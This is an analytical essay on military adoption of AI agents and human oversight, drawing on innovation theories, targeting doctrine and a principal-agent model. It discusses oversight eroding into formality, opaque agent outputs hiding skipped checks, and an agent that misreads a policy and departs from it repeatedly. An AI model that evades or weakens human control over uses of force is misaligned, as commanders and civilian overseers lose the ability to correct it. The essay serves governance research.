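# How armed forces adopt autonomous AI agents, and what happens to human oversight

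## Armed services, AI agents and the meaning of oversight

Armed forces have begun to use AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out steps toward a goal a person gives them, with little or no human direction at each step. Agents summarize diplomatic cables and present targeting options to commanders. Related software keeps a drone on course when its radio link fails, or coordinates many drones at once. To adopt such a technology, a force has to buy it, train people to use it, and rewrite its doctrine, the official account of how it intends to fight.

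The main dispute concerns oversight, which means the ability of operators, commanders, reviewers and civilian authorities to know what a system does, correct it and hold someone responsible. This requires more than a person pressing "approve". In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

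### Who buys, who commands and who authorizes

Most states put their armed services (army, navy, air force) under a civilian ministry of defense. In the United States this is the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The United States splits the work further than most, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the chain of command describes how. The services recruit, draw up budgets, train units and buy weapons, but they do not run wars. Combatant commands, such as Central Command, direct operations with forces that the services supply. Each is a headquarters under a four-star officer. Orders go from the President to the Secretary of Defense, a civilian, and then to the combatant commander. Congress declares war, approves funding and makes rules for the forces.

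Congress settled this arrangement in 1986, after failures in Iran in 1980 and Lebanon in 1983 that some observers blamed on confusion over whether the services or the commands were in charge. As a result, the people who choose a software system and the people who fight with it have different superiors. An Army office may sign the contract for a targeting tool that a Central Command officer uses years later, in a war its staff had not anticipated.

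The Pentagon now wants to narrow that gap for drones. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", so that one combatant command could do some of the services' current work. The command does not exist yet, but Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a target of October 1, 2027 for its first working capability. Congress must pass a law to create a new combatant command, though the project's leaders wrote that the Secretary could delegate existing authorities if it did not.

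### Three levels of military autonomy

The lowest level is on board the weapon. Most drones depend on a continuous link to a pilot, which jamming, hills or distance can cut. On-board autonomy lets a drone keep operating without that link. It may navigate without GPS, recognize a target or, in the most ambitious designs, plan its own route and choose what to strike. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

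Target recognition and navigation aids are routine in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They judged that nobody had fielded a drone able to do the whole job alone, and that Russia had come closest with a model called the V2U. But they also wrote that Russia was already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they use different definitions of full autonomy. US policy does not forbid fully autonomous weapons, and senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing them.

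Orchestration software combines sensor data, assigns targets and tasks, and coordinates many weapons or vehicles. It is needed because even a single hit with small drones takes three to six people, by Bondar and Mande's count: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer for the payload, and a commander who makes the decision. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types. Its Delta software combines feeds from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' chatbot reports, and helps keep the drones out of one another's way. The nearest US counterpart, the Maven Smart System, fuses data and flags possible targets, but does not yet direct thousands of drones in real time. Software that runs the whole chain from detection to strike without an operator is forecast but does not yet exist. Analysts already disagree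 about how to change the US directive on autonomous weapons. Bondar and Mande want it redrawn to cover such software, while Tan argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that it only needs updating.

The third level is staff work, the gathering, drafting and sorting that a headquarters does before a commander decides anything. Agents and simpler AI tools have spread fastest here. During the war with Iran that began in February 2026, data specialists sat beside the operators of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, and produced about 33 apps in two weeks. One tool went through State Department cables and summarized those that affected bases and overflight rights. Another gave the commander an account of the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, when four or five people had previously needed hours to prepare it. These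 figures come from the command's own chief data and AI officer, whom Vincent interviewed for *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude through Maven in the same war.

The US military is also adopting agents for targeting. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a press release of June 2026, announced agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and produce options for commanders "within seconds". Pentagon officials stress that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. That may well be true in the directive's sense, since a commander still decides, but the commander chooses from options the agents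 have already selected.

Much else is ordinary office work, or still an experiment. More than three million Pentagon personnel are meant to have access to a portal of commercial AI models, which OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model joined in August 2026; Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the unclassified uses of ChatGPT there. Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team made of agents, Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported, which is some way short of fielding one. COA-GPT, an agent for battlefield planning, was still a research testbed in the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. And CSET, a research center at Georgetown University,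 has studied whether decision-support software could shorten the 72-hour cycle in which planners prepare each day's air sorties. (A decision-support system recommends; the formal decision stays with a person.)

### One strike, from detection to damage assessment

US officers learn targeting as a cycle of six phases. The Joint Chiefs of Staff student guide lists them as the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. Planned strikes go through the whole cycle. For targets that turn up too late for the full cycle, Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine (2018) gives a shorter sequence within the execution phase: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess.

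A target sheet in a briefing by Van Hoofstat (2017) shows how people can change a strike during planning, even when the target seems lawful. The proposed strike would use a Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb, against a military headquarters to reduce attacks on civilians in Tripoli. The collateral damage estimate is at level 5, which requires staff to estimate casualties. The sheet gives two figures, evidently for expected casualties, of 250 by day and 12 by night. Below them is the restriction "Night time attack only".

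Suppose a drone finds a similar headquarters today, and the staff use the shorter sequence.

| Step | What a person can do | What may change when software takes the step over |
|---|---|---|
| Find: a sensor picks up antennas and guarded vehicles at a building | An analyst can dismiss the sighting or ask for a second look | Software searches far more imagery, but the analyst sees only what it flags |
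| Fix: staff locate the building and establish what it is | An analyst can withhold positive identification; staff can check the no-strike list | A confidence score replaces an analyst's reasons, and an outdated database entry can pass unnoticed |
| Track: sensors keep watch | An observer can report that civilians have arrived and ask for a pause | Software watches many sites at once, and people learn of a change only if it triggers an alert |
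| Target: staff choose a weapon and estimate harm; the commander decides | Lawyers and staff can object; the commander can approve, refuse or alter the strike, for instance by waiting for night | Software ranks the options, and the commander may never see those it ranked low |
| Engage: a crew or drone attacks | The crew can abort before release, and sometimes afterward over a data link | The weapon itself matches sensor data to a target, and a stop requires a working link and enough time |
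| Assess: staff examine the damage | Analysts and investigators can review the decision, record civilian harm and correct the data | If the same model picks the target and grades the result, it can repeat its own mistake |

Two of these checks, positive identification and the no-strike list, are less simple than a box on a screen suggests. In a comment attached to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy insisted that positive identification belongs to the "fix" step only when the targeting is dynamic, meaning that it follows the short sequence. In a planned strike, the people who identified the building may have done so long before, and the pilot may never meet them. Attacking something on the no-strike list may break the law, or only a policy or a rule of engagement, depending on why it was listed, and a program that stores the list as forbidden coordinates doesn't keep that reason.

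The larger change comes when software takes over several steps in a row. The commander still formally approves the target at the same stage, but in the older process several people had already had a chance to doubt it by then. If software finds targets, fixes their locations and ranks them, the commander may be the first person to judge them.

Jules Hurst's essay in the Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2025) offers a useful rule for when algorithms that identify objects should run unsupervised. The likely harm must be small relative to the benefit, or reversible, or an operator must be able to limit the risk. A spam filter easily meets this test, and a summary of late cargo flights probably does too. A strike on a building is irreversible, so it would have to meet one of the other two conditions. Hurst adds that an algorithm lacks the context to detect its own mistakes.

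### In the loop, on the loop, and two standards of control

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* defines three phrases that recur in this debate. With a human "in the loop", a weapon engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that a person has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can select and engage targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon needs no further intervention once activated. These phrases describe the weapon much more than the person using it. An officer who accepts every target the software proposes is still in the loop, and so is a crew that fires a "fire and forget" missile at a target it chose.

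Diplomats and ethicists therefore tend to ask for meaningful human control, meaning that a person must understand a use of force and be able to direct or stop it. In November, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act now to preserve such control (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). No treaty on autonomous weapons defines "meaningful human control". At a United Nations conference in Geneva that month, states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes this instrument as having no clear content and no settled legal status.

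The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* recounts that several states at the Geneva talks have pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while US delegates held to the Pentagon's wording, which says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons explains that this requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. What counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. The phrase is meant to be flexible, but this is also the usual complaint about it; Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that it has lacked a clear definition.

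Suppose a commander sends a drone to circle over a stretch of desert for two hours and attack any air-defense radar it detects, with no communications link back. The commander has chosen the place, the time, the kind of target and the reason, so the attack could satisfy the US standard. Many supporters of meaningful human control would object that nobody can stop the drone if a bus pulls up beside a radar, although some would count a small area and a short time limit as a form of control. An officer who approves every strike but cannot tell why the software flagged a building does have a veto, but it is much more doubtful whether that veto amounts to meaningful control.

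### Four layers of oversight

Operators are the people closest to the machine: pilots, weapon crews, the analysts who check its output. They can refuse or abort, given time, information and a working link. They also need to be able to do the job themselves. Jensen, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, expects agents to let smaller staffs produce better options faster, but wants officers who can verify the recommendations and take over if networks fail. (The Pentagon's AI office helped pay for that study.)

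Commanders set the objective, the area and the limits, and approve the strikes that their rules reserve for them. They work mostly from summaries written by other people and, increasingly, by software.

The institutions that test and review weapons, including test offices, legal reviewers and investigators, do most of their work before a weapon reaches a unit and again after something has gone wrong. Rapid software development makes that schedule hard to maintain. The Transportation Command team aimed for a usable product within 24 hours, which is fine for a dashboard but alarming for a weapon. Agents are also harder to count than missiles. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported that a Pentagon intelligence security official spoke of letting people build their own agents and conceded that tracking how every agent performs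 is a major challenge. The article also reported that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

Civilian authorities (in the US, the President, the Secretary of Defense and Congress) decide whether to use force, write the rules and fund the systems. They have the most formal power but often the least information. The Congressional Research Service found no public way for Congress to directly track what combatant commands spend.

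A force can gain oversight at one layer while losing it at another. For example, it might test a drone more thoroughly than any before it but leave the operator no time to intervene. This is why people who look at the same technology disagree about how adoption will affect oversight. Some expect armed forces to keep oversight, because military institutions have their own reasons to want weapons that commanders can direct and answer for. Others expect it to weaken, because speed, rivalry and habit will turn human approval into a formality. A third group expects it to move from the operator at the moment of the strike to the people who design the software, test it and set its limits.

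## Theories of why armed forces adopt or resist new technology

Which of these expectations proves right depends partly on why armed forces adopt new technology. Whoever gets a new weapon adopted, whether a minister, an admiral or a sergeant who modifies equipment, usually has a lot of influence over how people supervise it afterward. Scholars of military innovation have argued since the 1980s about who drives adoption.

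Theories of military innovation start from the fact that armed forces have reasons both to change and to resist change. A force that fails to change may lose its next war, but it is also a large organization whose routines took years to perfect and whose officers have built careers on those routines. *Evolving towards military innovation* (Neads, Farrell and Galbreath, 2023) describes the standard picture as long stasis with an occasional sudden leap. Scholars disagree about what causes the leaps. *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017) follows a 2006 survey by Adam Grissom in sorting the explanations into four schools, which attribute innovation to relations between civilians and officers, competition between services, competition within a service, or culture. Two more theories, about the capacity to adopt and about delegation, fall largely outside these schools. None of the founding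 works deals with AI agents, so their implications for human control are inferences from the mechanism each work proposes.

### Civilian pressure and Fighter Command

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars and gave civilians the main role in changing military doctrine. In his account, armed forces left to themselves guard their independence, keep to familiar methods and prefer to attack, because an attacker chooses the time and place and so meets fewer surprises. Civilian leaders mostly accept this until a foreign threat grows. They then examine the military's plans closely, find them unsuited to the threat, and intervene. Because they lack technical knowledge, they need help from "mavericks", officers with unorthodox ideas who are willing to work with outsiders. Posen used organization theory to explain the military's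 inertia and balance-of-power theory to explain civilian intervention, and judged balance-of-power theory the more useful of the two.

The best-known case is the Royal Air Force. Between the wars its leaders believed in the bomber, partly because Britain's 200 defending fighters and 450 guns had caused less than a third of German bomber losses in the First World War. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World’s First Integrated Air Defense System* traces the change in policy to a 1937 review of military spending by Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defense. He concluded that Britain should confront Germany with a long war, for which it needed fighters more than bombers. Fighters were also cheaper and quicker to build. In 1938 the government cut bomber production and increased fighter production, which many airmen resented. By 1940 Fighter Command could cross-check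 radar reports, pass them through a communications network and send fighters to meet a raid, and it used this system to win the Battle of Britain.

Hugh Dowding, Fighter Command's first head, fits the role of the maverick. He came from research and development, which many RAF officers considered a dead end, and worked closely with a small scientific committee under the chemist Henry Tizard. But Fighter Command was formed in 1936, a year before Inskip's review, and Dowding had drawn up the specifications for the Hurricane and Spitfire fighters while working for the RAF itself. *‘Despised and Neglected’*, an article in the RAF's *Air Power Review*, challenges the old view that Britain neglected its fighters before the war and also discusses Posen's use of the case. Civilians clearly redirected the funding, but it is less clear that they had to overcome the air force to get the system built.

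If the theory is right, civilians can impose controls on AI agents that officers dislike, but only while they are paying attention. Foreign threats draw their attention, however, and ministers who feel threatened are more likely to ask for faster weapons than for extra checks on them. Their influence may also be brief. *Operationalizing Sea Power*, a study of US Navy doctrine from 1946 to 2016, found that civilian intervention played some part in change but seemed unable to make it last, because organizations "revert to their preferred path as soon as pressure is lifted". On this evidence, a rule that a Secretary of Defense announces after a scandal would need other support to outlast the Secretary's interest.

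### Promotion and the aircraft carrier

Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), thought that civilians mattered much less. In his account, peacetime innovation begins with senior officers whom the rest of the service already respects. They see that the conditions of war are changing and develop a "new theory of victory", which explains how their side will fight and win the next war. To win the ideological battle that follows inside the service, they create a promotion path so that young officers who practice the new method can rise to high command. Without such a path, able junior officers soon learn that the new specialty won't get them promoted, and they avoid it.

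US carrier aviation is the model case. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 to 1933, had commanded a battleship, so battleship officers could not easily dismiss him as a crank. He resisted a separate air corps and kept naval fliers inside the regular officer corps, where they could compete for the top posts. A 1926 law then reserved the command of aircraft carriers for qualified aviators and air observers, and ambitious officers sought to qualify. In 1935 William Halsey, a captain who had spent much of his career in destroyers, earned his pilot's wings at 52 to command the carrier *Saratoga*. When war came, the Navy had senior officers who understood what carriers could do. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* treats this kind of institutional learning as the step that decides whether a navy realizes a new technology's possibilities.

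Other schools can also cite the carrier as evidence. Congress passed the 1926 law, which is hard to explain with a theory that gives civilians so small a role. Moffett was also resisting Billy Mitchell, an Army aviator who wanted a single independent air force to take over the Navy's planes, and a scholar of rivalry between services would begin with that dispute.

Rosen's mechanism implies that how well a service controls AI agents will depend partly on which officers it promotes. If officers who are good at testing agents, finding their faults and insisting that units stop using them can become generals, the service will accumulate senior leaders who know how to control such software. If only those who field agents quickly are promoted to general, able junior officers will avoid specializing in testing. The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command could create a new path to high rank, but it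 is not yet clear which kind of officer would benefit. Pace is also a problem, because a service needs more than twenty years to turn a lieutenant into an admiral, while software teams now work in days.

### Rivalry and the Polaris missile

In the mid-1950s the US Air Force dominated the delivery of nuclear weapons and the budget that went with it. Navy leaders wanted a share, but many naval officers objected. Some thought it immoral to aim missiles at cities, and aviators feared losing money for their carriers. In 1955 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, bypassed them by setting up a Special Projects Office outside the Navy's regular technical bureaus. The office developed Polaris, a ballistic missile with a range of over a thousand miles. Submerged submarines could launch it, and an enemy would still have to find them even after destroying every American airfield in a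 surprise attack.

Cote (1996), in *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, compared two submarine-launched missiles, Polaris and the later Trident II, to test three explanations for doctrinal change: conflict between civilians and the military, bargaining within a service, and competition between services. Both missiles offered a better alternative to the land-based forces of their day. The Navy developed Polaris during intense competition with the Air Force and presented it as an alternative to bombers and land-based missiles. US nuclear doctrine changed, and the land-based forces became harder to destroy. By the time of Trident II, the two services were cooperating. The Navy offered the missile as a complement to the Air Force's weapons, doctrine did not change, and the land-based forces became no safer. Cote found that relations between the services explained the difference better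 than the other two explanations did, though the link was somewhat weaker for Trident II. Two cases can't establish a general law, but these two are well chosen because both missiles were technically superior and only Polaris changed doctrine.

Cote concluded that civilians can use this rivalry to change military doctrine. An analysis from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, similarly advises officials to give military leaders fewer chances to unite against civilian attempts at change. It also notes that scholars have found little evidence that larger budgets cause innovation.

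Rivalry between services could help humans keep control of AI agents because each service has a reason to report faults in the others' systems. An Army general with a competing drone, for example, would want to tell Congress if the Air Force's model kept flying after its operator ordered it home. The services lose this incentive once they agree to divide the money. But services compete for whatever civilians reward. If Congress rewards the first service to field a swarm, each has a reason to hurry and to keep quiet about faults in its own system. Since the 1990s, rivalry has sped the adoption of US drones in some cases and slowed it in others.

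Polaris also suggests that tools of oversight can discourage oversight. *The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky, 1972) examines how the program's managers dealt with the many people in Washington who could have interfered with it. They presented Polaris as unlike any competing project, drew potential critics into it, and moderated their demands to keep long-term support. They also cultivated a reputation for brilliant management, helped by the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), a method of breaking a project into tasks and charting which delays would hold up the rest. PERT made the program famous around the world. Sapolsky found that it served as much to protect the program from outside interference as to manage it. Outsiders who saw the charts assumed that somebody had the project under control and left it alone. A congressional committee that receives a live dashboard of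 every AI agent in the Pentagon might make the same assumption.

### Culture, and change from below

Armed forces in similar circumstances often draw different conclusions. Some scholars attribute this to culture, meaning the beliefs officers share about war and their profession. In *Imagining War* (1997), Elizabeth Kier examined France, one of Posen's cases. French politicians cut conscript service to one year in 1928, partly because the left distrusted a professional army. French officers believed that one-year conscripts could fight only slow, tightly scripted battles, so they wrote a defensive doctrine. Kier argued that the officers reached this conclusion because of what they already believed about conscripts, and that nothing about short service forced it on them.

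Dima Adamsky, in *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), compared how three countries responded to precision weapons and the sensors that guide them. Soviet theorists saw early that this technology would transform war, although Soviet industry lagged behind. Americans built the weapons and worked out the theory about a decade later. Israelis were the first to use them in battle but the last to develop a theory. Griffin summarizes three ways that Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff found a military's culture can change: senior leaders reshape it, an external shock forces it to change, or the force copies other professional militaries.

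Two armies could therefore buy the same AI agent and supervise it differently. Officers who expect subordinates to act on a broad statement of the commander's intent may come to treat the agent as another subordinate. A headquarters that dictates every move may prefer to use agents to monitor its own officers. If armed forces copy one another, lax supervision can spread as easily as careful supervision.

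Some direct evidence on AI comes from Neads and colleagues, who interviewed serving Australian Army officers about its use in command and control. The officers' attitudes had grown out of their shared experience with an earlier, decades-long effort to digitize the army, and a rough consensus was forming about where automation should go next. Neads and colleagues conclude that armies sometimes change by gradual agreement, without a sharp break or civilian intervention. They also defend officers who object to a new technology. Unlike scholars, these officers have to decide before anyone knows how it will perform in battle, so their resistance may be honest professional doubt. However, interviews about future systems only record what officers expect to do, and an officer may act differently when a target is about to leave the area.

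Grissom complained in 2006 that all four schools looked for change at the top. In the Spanish Civil War, German anti-aircraft crews turned their 88-millimeter guns on tanks, a use no minister or visionary general had planned. An official review in 1937 dismissed the gun for that purpose, but it became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan produced many studies of this kind of bottom-up change, but Greco finds in *Tactical Innovation in the Military* (2025) that most research effort still goes into innovation at the level of whole services and above.

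Those studies also show the limits of improvisation by units. Soldiers who armored and armed their own cargo trucks formed informal networks that solved the immediate problem but did not necessarily produce lasting change in the army. Griffin also cites Sergio Catignani's research on the British in Afghanistan, which suggests that when units improvise well, the institution can face less pressure to learn.

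AI agents are unusually well suited to bottom-up innovation, because a staff officer can build one without a factory or a budget line. The officer may oversee the agent very well at first, knowing its quirks and being able to stop using it. But reviewers may not know it exists, and within two or three years the officer will move to another posting, leaving the agent with people who know only that it has always worked.

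### The price of a drone and the price of reorganizing

Adoption-capacity theory, which Michael Horowitz set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that once a new way of fighting has been shown to work, whether a force copies it depends on whether the force can meet the financial and organizational demands. The financial demands depend on how much each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organizational demands depend on how far the force must change its recruitment, training, doctrine and careers. To judge whether a force can manage such changes, Horowitz looked at how broadly it defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is, since older organizations tend to accumulate groups that can block reform.

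A force may have the money for a new technology but be unable to make the organizational changes it requires, or the reverse. Carrier warfare demands both, since it takes an enormous ship and a generation of people who can operate it, and very few navies have mastered it. Early nuclear weapons cost a fortune but fitted into existing bomber forces with relatively little disruption. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing but would have disrupted established groups such as the Provisional IRA, which already had working methods and members trained in them, and such groups mostly did not adopt it.

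Cheap drones and AI software lower the financial hurdle for a simple reason: somebody else has paid for much of the development. Makers of phones and hobby aircraft drove down the price of cameras, batteries and motors. Commercial AI companies train their models for civilian customers, and an armed force can buy access. (Running a large model still takes a lot of computing, so "cheap" is relative.)

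Small drones reduce the money needed for adoption much more than the organizational work. Armed forces still have to recruit and train crews. Staff have to keep the no-strike list current, testers have to examine each new version of the software, and commanders have to learn when to distrust it. Low prices can make some of this work harder because forces buy more units. An air force that buys a hundred expensive aircraft can inspect every one, but no test office could inspect all the drones that Ukraine uses up each month.

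On this theory, oversight suffers because a force can buy technology faster than it can reorganize, so for a time people use software that their organization has not yet learned to check. A force can avoid this gap by fitting the technology to its old structure, for instance by keeping every existing approval and using the agent only to speed up clerical work. It then keeps its controls but loses much of the speed it paid for.

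AI might also reduce the organizational change needed to adopt it, since an agent can write its own instructions, train its users and translate between incompatible databases. Transportation Command's quickly built apps are some evidence for this, but they depended on the data specialists embedded with its operators, and embedding them was itself an organizational change.

### Civilians as principals, officers as agents

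Adoption theories explain who takes up a technology, while Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) is about whether officers do what civilians want. Feaver borrowed a model from economics in which a principal delegates work to an agent, who knows more about the work and may have different aims. Here elected civilians are the principal and the armed forces are the agent, a term unrelated to software agents. In Feaver's terms, officers "work" when they do what civilians would want if civilians knew everything the officers know. Otherwise they "shirk", even if they put in eighteen-hour days to delay a policy.

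Civilians can monitor officers in several ways. They can send auditors and inspectors on regular rounds, or they can wait for journalists, think tanks or a rival service to raise the alarm. They can also choose officers who share their views, which reduces the need to watch them. Monitoring costs time and money, so civilians never watch everything. The core of the officer's choice is a simple condition. An officer departs from civilian wishes when

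gain from departing > chance of detection × penalty if detected.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Feaver's full model also includes the civilians' decisions about how closely to monitor and whether to punish, which matter because a penalty that is never imposed does not deter.

Suppose the Secretary of Defense requires an analyst to examine the original imagery before a commander approves any target an AI agent proposes. One commander would like to skip the check to strike more targets each day. The penalty for doing so is loss of command. The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

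| Invented case | Gain from skipping | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper files that inspectors sample | 20 | 10% | 100 | 10 | Commander skips the check |
| Machine records that auditors can search | 20 | 60% | 100 | 60 | Commander keeps the check |
| Opaque software | 20 | 4% | 100 | 4 | Commander skips the check |
| Machine records, with more to gain from speed | 70 | 60% | 100 | 60 | Commander skips the check |

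Suppose a commander gains 20 units by skipping a check and loses 100 if caught. With paper files, inspectors find one violation in ten, so the expected penalty is only 10 and the commander skips the check. If software records which images each analyst opened and for how long, an auditor can search a month of strikes in an afternoon. The chance of detection rises to 60 percent, and the check is no longer worth skipping. Any chance above 20 percent would deter the commander, because the expected penalty would exceed the gain.

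Opaque software, by contrast, makes it harder to check an analyst's work. Suppose the agent merges imagery, intercepted calls and its own earlier judgments into a single confidence score, and the file is marked "reviewed" whether the analyst spent ten minutes on the target or one second, so an inspector can no longer tell which happened. To restore obedience through punishment alone, civilians would need a penalty above 500, more than five times as bad as losing a command, and they may not have one that severe.

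The last row shows why better records may not be enough. The software can make disobedience easier to catch, but if agents propose targets much faster than analysts can examine them, each check delays more strikes and the commander gains more by skipping it. In this example, that gain outweighs the risk of being caught, even with a good system of detection.

Many officers obey because they believe they should, whatever the odds of detection, and the model can represent this only clumsily, as a smaller gain from disobeying. The model also covers only deliberate departures from policy, but an AI agent that misinterprets a policy can depart from it repeatedly without anyone having chosen to. Civilians can't punish the software, but they can punish the people who configured it or approved its use, if they can identify them. They can also try to make a departure physically impossible, as they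 did with locks on nuclear weapons.

### What the theories predict, and whether they can

| Theory | Human control should hold where | Human control should weaken where |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian intervention | Ministers and legislators keep watching after the first scare | A foreign threat makes them want speed, or they lose interest |
| Promotion paths | Officers who test and restrain AI agents can reach high rank | Only officers who field them quickly can |
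| Rivalry between services | Services expose the faults in one another's systems | Services close ranks, or civilians reward only speed |
| Culture | Officers regard checking as part of command | Officers regard it as an obstacle, or copy a force that does |
| Change from below | Users understand the tools they built | Tools outlast their makers before reviewers learn of them |
| Adoption capacity | Training and reorganization keep up with purchases | Cheap purchases run ahead of both |
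| Principal and agent | Civilians can detect departures and will punish them | Software hides departures or raises the gain from them |

Most of these theories explain adoption after the fact, which is the main objection to such a table. Scholars who wrote about Fighter Command knew that it had won and could look back for the minister or maverick who made the difference. With so few cases and so many possible causes, several theories can fit the same story, as in the carrier's case. Grant (2020), in *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, applied the main perspectives to ten Air Force and Navy drone programs and found that none was enough by itself. The services' choices depended on usefulness and steady funding, while ideas and beliefs strengthened or weakened the case. Grant also doubted that civilian leaders still have great influence over military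 institutions, which would weaken Posen's mechanism in the United States.

Except for Feaver's, these theories also address whether a force will adopt a new way of fighting, and often whether it will fight better as a result, rather than how it will be overseen. A navy can become superb at carrier warfare under close civilian control or hardly any, so its success with carriers does not show how closely civilians controlled it.

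Adoption and oversight depend on many of the same things. Promotion boards decide which officers will command with AI agents and which will be senior enough to object to them. Competition between services affects both what they build and what Congress hears about their failures. Someone who knows how a force adopted a system therefore knows something about who can question it, even if they can't say whether the system will win a war. This is only a reason to expect a connection between adoption and oversight, and evidence is needed to establish how strong it is.

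The theories also make some conflicting predictions, so evidence can count against them. If the Pentagon merged the services' drone programs, adoption-capacity theory would give some reason to expect better oversight, because scarce testers and engineers would work in one place. Cote's argument would give a reason to expect worse oversight, because no rival would remain to report the program's faults. If a service began promoting its software testers to general but its commanders kept approving targets without reviewing them, that would be hard to reconcile with Rosen's argument about promotion.

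## The view that military institutions will keep humans in control

The most hopeful forecast is that officers will keep control of AI agents because their profession already gives them reasons to. Armed forces hold commanders responsible for what their units do, punish people who lose control of weapons, and prefer equipment that behaves consistently. They also adopt new equipment slowly, which gives testers and lawyers time to find faults. If this forecast is right, a professional force normally comes close to meeting the favorable conditions in the theories of innovation, such as having officers who regard checking as part of command.

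### Responsibility and the wish for predictable tools

Before an attack, a commander has to judge that it serves a military purpose and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander is responsible for that judgment, whatever software supplied the information. Officers therefore have a duty to stay in charge. They also have a personal reason to do so, because an officer who orders a strike on a recommendation that nobody can explain could be blamed for a mistake and be unable to justify the decision.

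Jesse Crifasi makes this argument about Army targeting in a collection from the Modern War Institute. Crifasi wants AI used throughout the process, including to recognize targets and match weapons to them, but rules out methods whose answers cannot be explained. Because commanders are directly responsible for complying with the law, Crifasi calls such opacity "a legal showstopper". Crifasi says Army doctrine should name the points where a person has to intervene.

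Ramos (2026), a former platoon leader, gives a more personal version of the argument in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describing a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into the fight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing. Ramos authorized the platoon to fire, and it hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. Ramos told the commander at once that "it was my decision and my responsibility".

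Ramos thinks that software able to compare the sensor feeds and flag contradictions might have helped that day, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. In close combat, though, soldiers have to infer intent. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos wants a person to make that call. That day's events are an awkward example for this argument, since every human check reached the same wrong conclusion. They are better evidence that someone will answer for an error than that human judgment prevents errors. Ramos argues for what the Army should do but gives little reason to expect that it will, since he also believes the temptation to remove people from lethal decisions is growing.

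Some serving officers have also been cautious about AI. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson, who commands the Army's special operations forces, telling a Senate committee in May 2026 that AI "is not a replacement for human decision-making". A defense official also told Steckler that a warship captain who faced Houthi attacks in 2024 put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

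Slow change can help such officers. The US Army needed from 2013 to 2025 to settle on a new fitness test, and weapons take longer to change. The Navy signed the contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012, and it first flew a year later, but it needed six more years of development and safety assessment before it could go on operations. By contrast, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire. But long testing does not guarantee safety. The Fire Scout had a series of accidents in 2020, and the Navy later decided to retire it.

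### Australian officers and the lessons of digitization

Neads and colleagues interviewed 17 serving officers and one defense civil servant in 2020 for their Australian Army study of automated command and control (planning, directing and supervising forces). They chose people from varied roles to get a range of professional opinion. The Army's research center paid for part of the work.

Most of the officers accepted that AI could speed up the tedious parts of planning, such as analyzing terrain. They were much less sure about handing decisions over to it. One asked how officers could trust decision tools "when we don't understand the AI algorithms". Another said that commanders dislike a decision process that is not their own, and are "even less comfortable if decisions are vested in machines".

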